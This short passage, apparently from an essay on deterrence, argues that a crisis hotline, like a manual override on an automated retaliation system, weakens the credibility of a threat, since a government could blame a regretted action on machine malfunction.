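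A hotline could still prevent a malfunction from becoming a war if the other side believed the caller. But a government that regretted carrying out a threat could also use the hotline to blame the machine. A rival that expected such a call would have more reason to defy the threat, so a hotline has some of the same bargaining disadvantage as an override.
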